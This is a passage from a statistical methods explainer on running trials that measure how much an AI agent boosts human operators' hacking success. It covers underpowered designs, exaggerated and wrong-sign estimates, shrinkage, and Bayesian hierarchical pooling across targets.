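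Stopping early saves budget but makes the estimated uplift less accurate. At the halfway point the standard error is 15 points, so the trial stops only if the estimated uplift is at least 42 points. The true uplift is 30 points, but the average estimate from trials that stop early will be about 50. Stopping also fixes the sample for every other contrast, so a trial that stops at 40 operators because the uplift is clear has little chance of answering questions about synergy or an interaction.

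Unequal groups also increase the sample size needed in sequential designs, which test the data as they accumulate. In the simulations reported in *Sequential boundaries approach in clinical trials with unequal allocation ratios* (Jafari, Ayatollahi and Behboodian, 2006), a 2:1 split raised the average sample size by 12%, the same increase as in a fixed design.

A safer interim check ignores which condition each operator was in. If none or all of the first ten operators have solved the target, the researchers can replace it, and this has little effect on the false-positive rate. The check requires operators to take part in sequence, which a single 24-hour competition does not allow.

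### Sharing targets and protocols

Several institutions can together run a trial that none of them could afford alone. Suppose five institutions each recruit 20 operators per condition, and every operator attacks four targets. If τ is 0.20, each institution's estimate of the average uplift has a standard error of 13.8 points. If all five use the same four targets and combine their results, the standard error falls to 10.9 points. If each uses a different set of four, it falls to 6.2 points. Institutions therefore gain more precision by sharing a protocol and using different targets than by all using the same ones, although one or two common targets would show whether their operators are comparable.

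Small differences in procedure can prevent this kind of pooling. Denker and colleagues could combine participants from four online events for most tasks because the set-up was the same. They could not add participants from their in-person and conference events, where the challenges differed in length and details. They had also slightly revised the remaining tasks after the first online event, so they could pool results on those tasks only from the later three. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise measures of uplift for hacking.

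Each institution in an AI trial should run all the conditions itself, during the same weeks. The GAMBiT team followed a nearly identical two-day protocol in three rounds, but it ran the round without the cues under study in November and December 2024 and a round with them in February and March 2025. If institutions divided the conditions of an AI trial this way, the agent could improve between rounds, and the comparison would include that improvement.

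Shared targets also have to stay secret. Once solutions circulate, operators can look them up and developers may train new models on them. Writing new challenges for every trial avoids this, but sharing is meant to reduce that expense.

### Leaving the interaction out

Researchers can also skip estimating the interaction. List and colleagues point out that an experiment with n factors has 2ⁿ combinations, but n + 1 of them are enough to estimate every main effect if there are no interactions. With three factors, that means four groups instead of eight, though the smaller design cannot be used to test whether interactions are absent.

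Neither dropping the interaction nor getting a non-significant test shows that it is absent. To support that claim, List and colleagues recommend equivalence testing. Researchers name the largest effect they would consider negligible, then test whether the true effect is smaller. If attempts succeed 40% of the time in both conditions and the true synergy is zero, a trial needs about 410 attempts per condition for an 80% chance of showing that synergy is within 10 points of zero. That is more than four times as many as it needs to detect a synergy of 20 points with the same power.

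For a team with 40 operators, the most defensible plan may be to assign 20 to each condition, name uplift as the only effect the team will test, and run the agent alone often enough to publish its success rate with an interval. Later researchers can then combine the success rates for both conditions and the agent alone with those from other trials. But the average uplift may not describe either newcomers or experienced operators. Recruiting only one of these groups gives an uplift that applies to that group, and leaves the comparison between the two to a trial large enough to make it.

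## How underpowered trials exaggerate or reverse an effect

Even if the researchers test only uplift, the 40-operator trial has little better than an even chance of a significant result, and a significant estimate is usually too large. Tests for interactions tend to have much lower power, so their significant estimates can be several times the true effect and sometimes have the opposite sign.

### Why significant estimates are too large

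The true uplift in the 40-operator trial is 30 points, and its estimate has a standard error of 15 points, so an estimate is significant only if it is at least 29 points from zero. An estimate of 45 points is therefore significant even though it is 50% too high, while a nearly correct estimate of 28 is not. The significant estimates average about 42 points. If the true uplift were 15 points, every significant positive estimate would be at least about twice the true value.

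Statisticians call this selection the significance filter and the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Chance makes some estimates too high and others too low, but these errors cancel out over all trials. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes the exaggeration to selective attention to significant results, rather than to sampling or the test itself. Researchers therefore avoid the bias if they publish their estimates whatever the p-values, but readers who hear only about the significant results still see estimates that are exaggerated on average.

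The medical literature shows signs of heavy filtering for statistical significance. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) took more than a million results from papers published between 1976 and 2019, divided each estimate by its standard error, and plotted the values. Strikingly few fell between −2 and 2, roughly the non-significant range, which they attribute to selective reporting.

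Noise can carry a small effect past the significance threshold, and a small trial has more noise, so a significant result from one is not especially strong evidence of a large effect. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) discusses the opposite inference as a fallacy, using a study with 40% power. The researchers running such a study might reason that significance was unlikely with so much noise, so the effect must be strong.

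### Calculating the exaggeration ratio and the sign error

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose measuring both problems by asking what would happen if researchers repeated a study many times with the same design. The calculation starts with a plausible true effect D, which has to come from outside the study, and the study's standard error s. It then gives the power, by the formula used earlier, and two further numbers:

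sign error = Φ(−1.96 − D/s) / power

exaggeration ratio = average size of the significant estimates / D

Here D is positive, and Φ is the normal probability function from the power formula. The sign error, or Type S error, is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M error (M for magnitude), ignores the sign of the estimates. Gelman and Carlin calculate it by simulation, drawing thousands of estimates around D and averaging the size of those that are significant. Van Zwet and Cator's proof also supplies an exact formula. Writing θ for D/s and φ for the height of the normal curve, the ratio is

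1 + [φ(1.96 − θ) + φ(1.96 + θ) − 2θΦ(−1.96 − θ)] / (θ × power)

Only the ratio of the true effect to the standard error matters, so one table covers every trial whose estimate is roughly normal.

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign, among significant estimates | Wrong sign, among all estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 9.4 | 24% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% | 31% |
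| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% | 16% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | about 1 in a million | 0.3% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. When the true effect is one standard error, 16% of all estimates have the wrong sign, but most of these are close to zero and far from significant. A significant estimate with the wrong sign has to miss the truth by almost three standard errors. Significant results are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect than non-significant ones, although at 6% power they still have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. The p-value is different from both columns and can be below 0.05 however high the sign error is.

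The threefold exaggeration mentioned earlier, for interactions half the size of the main effect, comes from a simulation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Gelman drew a million estimates around a true effect of 0.7 standard errors, and the significant ones averaged 2.4 standard errors. Out of 1,000 studies with that true effect, about 108 would find a significant interaction, and about four of those would have the wrong sign.

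Gelman and Carlin apply the method to a published claim that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between parts of the menstrual cycle. The p-value was 0.035, which implies a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls had moved by only 7 points in total during that election campaign, so Gelman and Carlin thought 2 points was near the upper end of what was plausible. If the true effect were 2 points, a significant estimate would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and would exaggerate the size of the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average.

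Significant results from a large sample can still exaggerate or reverse an effect if the true effect is small enough. Another of their examples is a study of 2,972 people, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. Other research on birth ratios usually finds differences of about 1 percentage point. If the true difference were 1 point, 19% of significant estimates would have the wrong sign, and significant estimates would on average be eight times the size of the true difference. If it were 0.3 points, about 40% would have the wrong sign, and they would on average be about 25 times the true size.

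Randomised trials can also exaggerate effects. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used the results of 23,747 medical trials to estimate their actual power. Researchers design most such trials for 80% or 90% power, but the median was 13%, and at that level the exaggeration ratio is 2.9. They suggest that power was low because many treatments work less well than the planners hoped. Among results that only just reached significance, the typical exaggeration was 1.7, which is lower than 2.9 because trials of strong treatments reach significance more often and exaggerate less.

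### Exaggeration in the 40-operator trial

The table below applies the same formulas to the 40-operator trial, with 20 attempts per condition on one target. Synergy is the team's rate minus the agent's, assuming the researchers named the agent as the baseline in advance.

| Contrast | True value | Smallest significant estimate, either sign | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign, among significant estimates | Wrong sign, among all estimates |
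|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | +30 points | 29 points | 42 points | 1.4 | almost none | 2% |
| Synergy | +20 | 30 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Additive interaction | −10 | 36 | 45 | 4.5 | 7% | 30% |
| Excess over independent attempts | +2 | 29 | 34 | 17 | 35% | 45% |

The trial might miss the uplift, but a significant estimate of it will almost certainly have the right sign and will average 1.4 times the true effect.

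Any significant estimate of the additive interaction would be at least 3.6 times its true size. Out of 1,000 trials, about 78 would find a significant negative interaction and 6 a significant positive one. The estimates in those 6 trials would be +36 points or more, but the largest interaction these two partners could reach is +30.

The other 916 trials would report a non-significant interaction. About 30% of all the estimates would be positive even though the true interaction is negative, so researchers who describe a non-significant result as a trend, as they often do, can get the direction wrong. For the excess over independent attempts, the direction of the estimate is almost uninformative.

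Confidence intervals don't solve the problem. Van Zwet and Cator prove that if a trial's power is 50% or less, the 95% interval around a significant estimate contains the true effect less than 95% of the time. In the 40-operator trial, such intervals contain the true effect about 63% of the time for the interaction and 17% for the excess. For uplift, where power is just over 50%, they still contain it 95% of the time.

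All these figures apply to one target. If the researchers want to claim the same uplift for similar targets, and the true uplift varies between targets with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error rises to 25 points, as calculated earlier. An estimate must then be at least 49 points to be significant, and significant estimates average about 63 points, or 2.1 times the true uplift. Researchers can't measure this variation with data from one target. Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024, *Meta-analysis with a single study*) warn of the same problem in medicine, where treating one study's effect as the general effect understates the uncertainty.

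### When the better partner is chosen from the results

If researchers look at the results to decide which partner does better alone, they bias the estimate of synergy against the team.

Suppose the operators and the agent both truly succeed 40% of the time, with 20 attempts each. One will usually score higher by chance. The benchmark is the higher score, which equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them, so any gap raises it. By van Zwet and Cator's formula for the average size of a noisy difference, two equal partners will differ by about 0.8 standard errors on average. The standard error of the difference here is 15.5 points, so the average gap is about 12 points and the benchmark is on average about 6 points too high.

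If the team also succeeds 40% of the time, the true synergy is zero, but the estimate will average −6 points. Ignoring ties, the team will have the highest of the three scores in only one trial in three. Comparing the team with the higher-scoring partner at the usual threshold would produce a significant negative synergy in about 4.5% of trials and a significant positive one in about 0.5%, instead of 2.5% each. If the real synergy were 5 points, the average estimate would still be slightly negative.

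The bias shrinks when one partner is clearly better, because chance then seldom changes which one scores higher. In the 40-operator trial, the agent's true rate is 10 points above the operators' rate, and the bias is about 2 points. Running the agent 100 times instead of 20 reduces it to about 1 point. If the partners were equal, each would need about 760 attempts to bring the bias down to 1 point.

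Picking the best of several agents makes these errors worse. Tang and colleagues ran twelve agent set-ups in their competition. If twelve set-ups each had a true success rate of 40% and were run 20 times, the best would score about 58% on average. A human-agent team that succeeded half the time would then seem to do worse than the agent alone.

Fixing the baseline in the pre-registered plan is a simpler way to avoid the bias than using half of the attempts to choose the better partner and the other half to estimate its success rate. Splitting the attempts works poorly in the 40-operator trial. With ten attempts each, researchers would mistakenly choose the operators about a third of the time, and because the operators are the weaker partner, this would overstate synergy by about 3 points.

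Choosing the better partner from the data might also bias reviews of many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner by 0.23 standard deviations on average. If both partners are equally good and each has n independent results, the bias is about 0.56/√n standard deviations. That is 0.08 with 50 results each, and it would reach 0.23 only with six. The bias could explain some of the negative average, but probably not most of it.

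### When researchers report the best of several results

Reporting only the best-looking result overstates what the team achieves. Suppose a trial has five targets, each with its own 20 teams and 20 agent runs, and the team and the agent alone both have a 40% chance of success on every target. The true synergy is zero, but the highest of the five estimates will average +18 percentage points, and there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five will be statistically significant. If the same operators attack all five targets, the estimates are somewhat correlated, which reduces both figures but doesn't remove the problem.

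Subgroup analysis produces the same result. If the researchers sort the 40 operators by background into four groups of ten, with five operators per condition in each group, and the agent raises everyone's success rate by 30 points, the estimated uplift in each group has a standard error of 30 points. On average, the group that seems to benefit most will show an uplift of about 61 points, and the group that seems to benefit least will show about −1. The researchers could then write a plausible explanation of why the agent helps web specialists but not network specialists, even though it helps both equally.

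Gelman describes a common version of this problem, in which researchers design a study around a main effect, fail to find it, and then use the interactions "to bail [them] out". Interaction estimates are noisier than the main-effect estimate, so the search is likely to turn up a large one. Gelman warns that interesting exploratory findings like these could be pure noise.

The usual correction for testing several contrasts is a stricter significance threshold, which produces fewer false positives. But van Zwet and Cator point out that it also reduces power and so makes the winner's curse worse. With the threshold of p < 0.005 that some researchers recommend for new claims about AI, the 40-operator trial would have only 21% power to detect the uplift, and its significant estimates would exaggerate the uplift more, averaging 51 points instead of 42.

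### Comparing significance between groups

If the agent's effect is significant among newcomers but not among experienced operators, that does not show that it helps newcomers more, though researchers sometimes conclude this after testing each group separately. Gelman gave an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a post on his blog Statistical Modeling, and published the argument with Hal Stern in 2006. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error, which is not. The difference is 15, with a standard error of 14, so chance could easily explain it.

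The 100-operator trial described at the start has the same pattern. Suppose its estimates exactly match the true uplifts of 30 points for newcomers and 10 for experienced operators. Tested separately, the uplift has p = 0.02 for newcomers and p = 0.48 for experienced operators. The difference between the two uplifts is 20 points with a standard error of 19, which gives p = 0.29. If the trial were repeated many times, the uplift would be significant for newcomers but not for experienced operators in about 58% of the repeats, while the interaction test would be significant in only 18%.

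The groups in that trial really do differ, but the same pattern is common when they don't. If the agent adds 30 points in both groups and the test has 52% power in each, about half of all trials will show a significant uplift in exactly one group. Researchers who compare the two significance results would then report a difference that does not exist.

The problem also affects results with p-values far from the threshold. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would ignore the first and treat the second as strong evidence, but the two estimates differ by only 1.1 standard errors of their difference. Researchers should therefore estimate the difference in uplift directly and report it with its interval, however wide that is.

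### Objections to Type S and Type M errors

The calculation depends on the true effect, which nobody knows, so Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of values based on earlier research or other evidence from outside the study. Like many statisticians, they advise against calculating power from a study's own estimate, because an exaggerated estimate makes the study look adequate. For example, if a trial estimates an uplift of 42 points with a standard error of 15, taking 42 as the true effect gives 80% power and an exaggeration ratio of 1.1. If earlier evidence suggests a true effect of 15 points, power is 17% and the ratio is 2.5.

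In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens and his colleagues (2025) make the more fundamental objection that the sign error is conceptually incoherent, because its only innovation is to rule out an effect of exactly zero. They say its probabilities match quantities researchers already have, namely the error rate of a test for an effect in one direction, or the false discovery rate, which is the share of significant results that are false. For exaggeration, they prefer to teach the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant, or to use p-uniform, a method that estimates an effect from significant results while allowing for the fact that only significant results were selected.

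This dispute is partly about names. At the usual threshold, a directional test limits significant estimates with the wrong sign to 2.5% of trials. At 6% power they occur in about 1.4% of trials, but they make up 24% of the significant results, which are mostly what readers see. A false discovery rate for claims about direction would measure that same share. Whether an effect can be exactly zero does matter in hacking trials, because the uplift is zero on a target that nobody can break with or without the agent. On other targets, an uplift of exactly zero is hard to believe.

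The critical effect size is useful in practice because calculating it requires no guess about the true effect. In the 40-operator trial, the estimated interaction has to be at least 36 points to be significant, so a reader who doubts that the true interaction could exceed 20 points can conclude that any significant estimate will be too large. But it doesn't show how often a significant estimate will have the wrong sign.

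Lakens also noticed that Gelman had called Type S and M errors a rhetorical tool that he doesn't typically use in practice. Gelman replied under the post that he regretted the word "rhetorical", which he also applies to p-values, and that he still recommends using Type S and M errors regularly. He seldom needs them himself because he seldom selects results by significance. He had given the same reason in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), which describes the concepts as imperfect but a step forward from power and the traditional error types.

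A hacking trial with 8% power will exaggerate a significant interaction about fivefold. Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) argues that Gelman's criticism of significance testing is outdated and largely ignores the debate psychologists had in the 1990s. That historical objection may be fair, but it doesn't change the calculation.

### Shrinking the estimate

If significant estimates are too large, researchers can correct them by moving them towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. Van Zwet and Cator use a simple version. They assume that the true effects in comparable studies average zero and have a standard deviation of ω. (They write it as τ, which here stands for variation between targets.) The corrected estimate is then

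corrected estimate = original estimate × ω² / (SE² + ω²)

where SE is the standard error. A noisy estimate shrinks a lot and a precise one hardly moves. The additive interaction in the 40-operator trial has a standard error of 18.6 points. If ω is 10 points, which puts nearly all true interactions between −20 and +20, a barely significant estimate of −36 becomes −8, close to the true value of −10. If ω is 20 points, it becomes −20.

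Shrinkage biases the estimate toward zero. With ω at 10 points and a true interaction of −10, the corrected estimates from repeated trials would average about −2, while the uncorrected ones would average exactly −10. Van Zwet and Cator answer that researchers never know the true effect and have to work from the estimate. Among trials with the same estimate, the corrected version is right on average and the original is too large, provided the assumption about ω is correct. They also prove that as the selection gets stricter, the corrected estimate's bias disappears and the original's gets worse.

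The choice of ω therefore matters a great deal. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn use the 23,747 medical trials to estimate how large true effects usually are relative to their standard errors, and shrink each new result accordingly. In the invented trial, the average significant estimate is an uplift of 42 points, with a standard error of 15. By their published figures, that estimate would shrink to about 30, which is the true uplift. But an estimate of 30, which was already correct, would shrink to 19.

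Both frequentist and Bayesian statisticians may reject the idea that a new trial resembles tens of thousands of older medical trials. The objection is stronger for hacking trials. A drug seldom raises a success rate from 30% to 60%, but an agent that can break a target alone might easily do so, and using medical data would then shrink the estimated effect too much. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of methods for online experiments, warns that a badly calibrated assumption about effect sizes can leave the exaggeration largely intact, or add to it if the assumption is biased upward. For an uplift measured on one target, results on other targets in the same trial are better evidence of what is plausible than any collection of drug trials. A hierarchical model uses those results to set how far each estimate should move.

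## Pooling results across targets with a Bayesian hierarchical model

A hierarchical model estimates the effect on each target and how much the effects differ between targets. It moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on that spread. The Bayesian version starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the values researchers find plausible before the trial. It then uses the results to update the prior to a posterior, the distribution over values that remain plausible afterwards. This suits small trials because every quantity comes with a range, including the spread between targets. When data are few, though, the posterior depends heavily on the prior.

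### The model line by line

Suppose operators attack several targets, some alone and some with the agent, and the agent also attacks the targets alone. For operator i on target j, with "~" meaning "follows the distribution", the model is

success ~ Bernoulli(p)

logit(p) = βH·H + βA·A + γj·H·A + si·H + dj

si ~ Normal(0, σs)

dj ~ Normal(0, σd)

γj ~ Normal(γ, τ)

In the first line, each attempt succeeds with probability p. The second line gives the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum. H is 1 if an operator takes part and 0 if not, and A is defined the same way for the agent. βH is therefore the log-odds for a typical operator working alone on an average target, and βA is the same quantity for the agent alone. γj is the further change in log-odds when the two work together on target j.

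The term si measures how far an operator's skill lies above or below the typical level, and dj measures how much easier a target is than the average one. Both follow normal distributions, whose spreads σs and σd are variance components like those used earlier to calculate how many operators and targets are needed, but in log-odds. The last line pools results by giving each target its own interaction, drawn from a shared distribution with mean γ and standard deviation τ, so the results on one target affect the estimate for another. Near a success rate of 50%, a τ of 0.8 in log-odds is about 20 percentage points.

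A single difficulty term assumes that each target is as hard for the agent as it is for people. If that is wrong, the model may attribute the mismatch to the interaction. Researchers with enough targets can fit separate difficulty terms for people and the agent.

Textbook models of an interaction also include a constant for the case with neither partner. In hacking, that case has a success rate of zero, whose log-odds are minus infinity, so the model has to omit the constant. Omitting it changes the meaning of γ, because a γ of zero now predicts that the team's log-odds equal the sum of the two partners' log-odds. In the 40-operator trial, the log-odds are −0.85 for operators alone and −0.41 for the agent alone. Their sum is −1.25, a success rate of 22%, which is worse than either partner alone. The true team rate of 60% corresponds to a γ of 1.66, and a team that merely matches independent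 attempts (58%) has a γ of 1.58. Centring the prior for γ on zero will therefore bias a small trial against the team.

Reasonable priors for such a trial would be Normal(0, 1.5) for βH and βA, which puts 95% of the probability on success rates between 5% and 95%, and Normal(1.6, 1.5) for γ. The spreads can't be negative, so a common choice for their priors is the half-normal, the positive half of a bell curve, here with scale 1 for σs and σd and 0.8 for τ. Its density is highest at zero, so it allows for targets that hardly differ and makes enormous differences unlikely. Before fitting the model, researchers can run a prior predictive check, in which they draw values from all the priors, calculate the success rates they imply, and judge whether those rates are plausible.

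### From log-odds back to percentage points

Software fits the model by drawing several thousand sets of parameter values from the posterior. For each draw, researchers calculate the three success rates on every target, then the contrast they chose in advance. The average of these contrast values is the estimate, and the middle 95% of them form a credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and priors are right.

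The same coefficient can mean very different gains in success rate, depending on the baseline rate. Raising an operator's success rate from 30% to 60% adds 1.25 to the log-odds. The same 1.25 raises a 5% rate to 16% and an 85% rate to 95%, gains of about 11 and 10 points instead of 30.

The calculation also has to average over operators. Suppose a typical operator succeeds 30% of the time alone and 60% with the agent, and skill has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The average success rates across all operators are then 33% and 58%, an uplift of 25 points. Researchers who put only βH, βA and γ into the formula would report the typical operator's 30-point uplift as the average.

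### Partial pooling by hand

Take five targets, and suppose that on one of them the estimated additive interaction is +40 points with a standard error of 25, which is about what seven attempts per condition would give. The other targets average +5, and the true interactions differ between targets with a τ of 10 points. The target's own result gets the weight

τ²/(τ² + SE²) = 100/(100 + 625) = 0.14

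and the pooled estimate is 5 + 0.14 × (40 − 5), or about +10 points. The formula is the one used earlier to shrink a single significant result, except that the estimate now moves towards the other targets' average instead of towards zero. The raw 95% interval runs from −9 to +89, and the pooled one from −8 to +28.

This calculation treats the +5 as exact. If it comes from only four other targets, each as noisy as this one, the +5 is uncertain too, and the full model gives an estimate of +16. Hand calculations that ignore that uncertainty shrink the estimate too far.

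Partial pooling lies between two simpler analyses. With no pooling, researchers report +40 for this target and ignore the other four. With complete pooling, they assume that the interaction is the same for every target and report the overall average, +12, for all five. The table gives the typical error of a target's estimate under each analysis, assuming a standard error of 25 points and a known average.

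| True spread between targets (τ) | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 points | 10 points | 9 points |
| 40 points | 25 points | 40 points | 21 points |

Partial pooling has the smallest error in both rows, but at a τ of 10 it hardly improves on complete pooling. Its advantage is that researchers don't have to decide beforehand which of the other two analyses is closer to the truth.

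### What pooling adds and what it cannot add

Partial pooling makes the estimates for individual targets steadier, sometimes much steadier. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) ran AI models on each task five times and used the results to predict success over 60 attempts. Treating each task separately gave errors of 13 to 15 points. Modelling all the tasks' success rates as draws from one shared distribution reduced the errors to 5 to 7 points on mathematics problems, and to 1.4 points on a benchmark with 3,600 questions. For predictions over five or fewer attempts, direct estimates were usually as good or better.

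Pooling also reduces the false discoveries that come from testing each target separately. With a τ of 10 and an average near zero, a raw estimate would have to reach about +132 points for the pooled interval to exclude zero, which is impossible. The same shrinkage would hide a real interaction of +40 points on one target.

Pooling adds no information about the average interaction. Five targets with a standard error of 25 points each give an average with a standard error of at least 11 points, with or without pooling. If the true average were −10 points, even complete pooling would detect it only about 15% of the time. Tironi and colleagues found the same limit with AI models, where data are easy to collect. With 30 tasks and five runs of each, their 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide, because 30 tasks are a small sample of the tasks that could have been chosen.

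### Choosing a prior for τ with few targets

So far we have assumed that τ is known. In a real trial the model has to estimate it, and four to eight targets provide little information about it. Gelman warned in 2006 that when there are few groups, the prior for their spread can strongly affect the results.

Suppose the five estimates are +40, +20, +10, 0 and −10 points, each with a standard error of 25. Their standard deviation is 19 points, less than chance alone would typically produce, so the simplest estimate of τ is zero. But these results rule out very little, because they would be 59% as likely if τ were 20 as if it were zero, and 18% as likely if it were 40.

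The sensible response is to run the analysis with several priors and report all the results. The table shows results for half-normal priors at three scales, each with a flat prior for the average.

| Scale of the prior for τ | Median τ before the data | Median τ after the data | Estimate for the +40 target | Standard error of the average | Typical error when predicting a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
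| 10 points | 7 | 6 | +15 | 12 | 15 |
| 20 points | 13 | 10 | +17 | 13 | 19 |
| 40 points | 27 | 13 | +19 | 14 | 25 |

The average is +12 in every row and its interval always includes zero, so the conclusion about the average doesn't depend on this prior. The prediction for a new target does depend on it: the typical error is 15 points under the first prior and 25 under the third, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right. Researchers who claim to predict the agent's effect on untested targets should therefore publish this table, or at least its first and last rows.

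Researchers can also put a prior on the average interaction, which is riskier. With the middle prior for τ and a Normal(0, 10) prior for the average, the estimate falls from +12 to +4.5 and its standard error from 13 to 8. Most of the added precision comes from the prior on the average. Using such a prior is reasonable if outside evidence supports it. The average synergy in the reviews by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone was −0.23 to −0.35 standard deviations, or about −11 to −17 points at success rates near 50%. But few of those tasks resembled hacking, so a wide prior that includes these values is easier to defend than a narrow one centred on them.

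### Three objections

The model assumes that targets are exchangeable, meaning that researchers have no reason, before seeing results, to expect a larger interaction on one target than on another. Researchers who pick targets by hand usually do have one. In their October 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of whether AI helped people was which partner did better alone. Combinations beat humans by a wide margin where the AI was the stronger partner, but not where the human was. A target that the agent often breaks alone should therefore show a larger uplift.

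When targets are not exchangeable, researchers usually add something they know about each one, such as the agent's solo success rate, to the last line of the model. The model then only has to assume that targets with similar solo rates are exchangeable. Five targets are enough for at most one such predictor. No adjustment makes the results apply to kinds of target that the researchers never considered.

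If none of seven operators breaks a target, the raw log-odds are minus infinity and an unpooled log-odds estimate does not exist. A pooled model gives a finite estimate. Suppose the other targets suggest a success rate of about 30%, with a weight equivalent to ten attempts. Adding seven failures gives 3 successes in 17 attempts, or 18%. This is more believable than 0%, since seven failures are quite compatible with a true rate of 20%. The estimate still comes largely from other targets, so the trial report should give the raw count beside it.

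A target that nobody ever breaks is harder to handle. It contains no information about the interaction in log-odds, so the model estimates that interaction from the other targets. After conversion to percentage points, the interaction there will correctly be close to zero, because all three success rates are close to zero.

The most serious objection is that the prior decides the answer. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, unintentionally give a good example. They imagine two AI models, A and B, that take three tests. On the first, which has 200 questions, B answers 115 correctly and A answers 100. On the others, which have 10,000 and 20,000 questions, both score 50%. When they resample the answers, the 95% interval for A's average minus B's is −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points. When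 they add priors worth about 4,000 answers per model, the interval is −2.1 to −0.3 points, and they conclude that B is better, which is true in their invented example.

However, Longjohn and colleagues set the priors at 50% accuracy for A and 52.5% for B, so they had already assumed the conclusion. If both models had the same 50% prior, the interval would run from about −1.0 to +0.7, which would not show which model is more accurate. The priors do also steady the noisy result from the small test, which is the reason the paper gives for using them.

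In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) defend Bayesian analysis against the charge of subjectivity by arguing that analysts have to state their assumptions, so others can criticise them. They add that a flat prior is also an assumption, and often a poor one, since researchers seldom believe that every level of performance is equally likely. This defence is convincing when researchers publish their priors with a sensitivity check, but much less so when readers have to search the code for them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for AI evaluation, avoids the problem by keeping to frequentist methods, though it concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian ones.

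### Five laboratory tasks in one model

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues shows the effect of pooling on real data on human uplift. Its main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks, and so few novices did so that the comparison was almost uninformative. Hong and colleagues chose the sample size using a simulation that assumed a success rate for each task. The observed rates below are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

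| Task | Planned, without and with models | Observed, without and with models | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | not in the simulation | 78% and 82% | +4 points |
| Cell culture | 53% and 58% | 55% and 69% | +14 |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% and 85.5% | 18% and 16% | −3 |
| Virus production | 42% and 63% | 12% and 18% | +6 |
| RNA measurement | not in the simulation | 7% and 10% | +4 |

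The simulation was nearly right about cell culture without the models, although Hong and colleagues say that task was easier than they had expected. It greatly overestimated success at cloning and virus production, both of which the main outcome required.

After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models to all five tasks. Two models allowed for differences in skill between participants (operator effects), and two used only the totals for each task. In each pair, one model pooled the effects across tasks and the other did not. The researchers then scored how well each model predicted results it had not seen, with higher scores being better. Including operator effects raised the score by more than 50, while pooling across tasks raised it by less than 2, from −310.8 to −309.0. The data therefore strongly supported operator effects but gave little basis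 for choosing between pooling and not pooling.

The pooled model that included individual skill estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of completing the three-task sequence by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the effect was positive. The ratio in the raw data was 0.79. Pooling reversed the direction of the estimate because participants with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and the pooled model used those results in estimating the effect on the fifth.

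A rough calculation shows how. In the raw counts, the odds ratios for the five tasks are 1.3, 1.8, 0.8, 1.7 and 1.6. They differ less than chance alone would usually make them differ, and their weighted average is about 1.4. If τ is 0.2 in log-odds, the estimate for cloning moves from 0.8 to about 1.3. (This ignores the fact that the same people attempted all the tasks.)

Whether to believe the reversal depends on whether the effects on the different tasks are exchangeable, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Hong and colleagues found that language models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for cloning, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect on cloning than on the other tasks. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so some of the benefit on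 virus production may be the cell culture benefit counted again.

For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, the model estimated a ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues take the upper limit as evidence that effects larger than about 2.6-fold are unlikely. This limit is useful because there are few measurements, but it depends on a between-task spread estimated from five tasks and on priors that the paper describes only as weakly informative, although the code is public. The other models gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks, as one would expect if pooling mostly redistributes information between tasks.

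### The HiBayES framework

Luettgau and colleagues at AISI developed HiBayES, which applies the same kind of model to tests of AI systems. In these tests, repeated answers belong to a question, questions to a subject, and subjects to a broader domain. Averaging everything first discards that structure.

In the first demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was about halfway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. The second demonstration compared two AI models on four benchmarks and found much the same differences as ordinary t-tests. This is expected with thousands of questions,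 because precise estimates hardly shrink.

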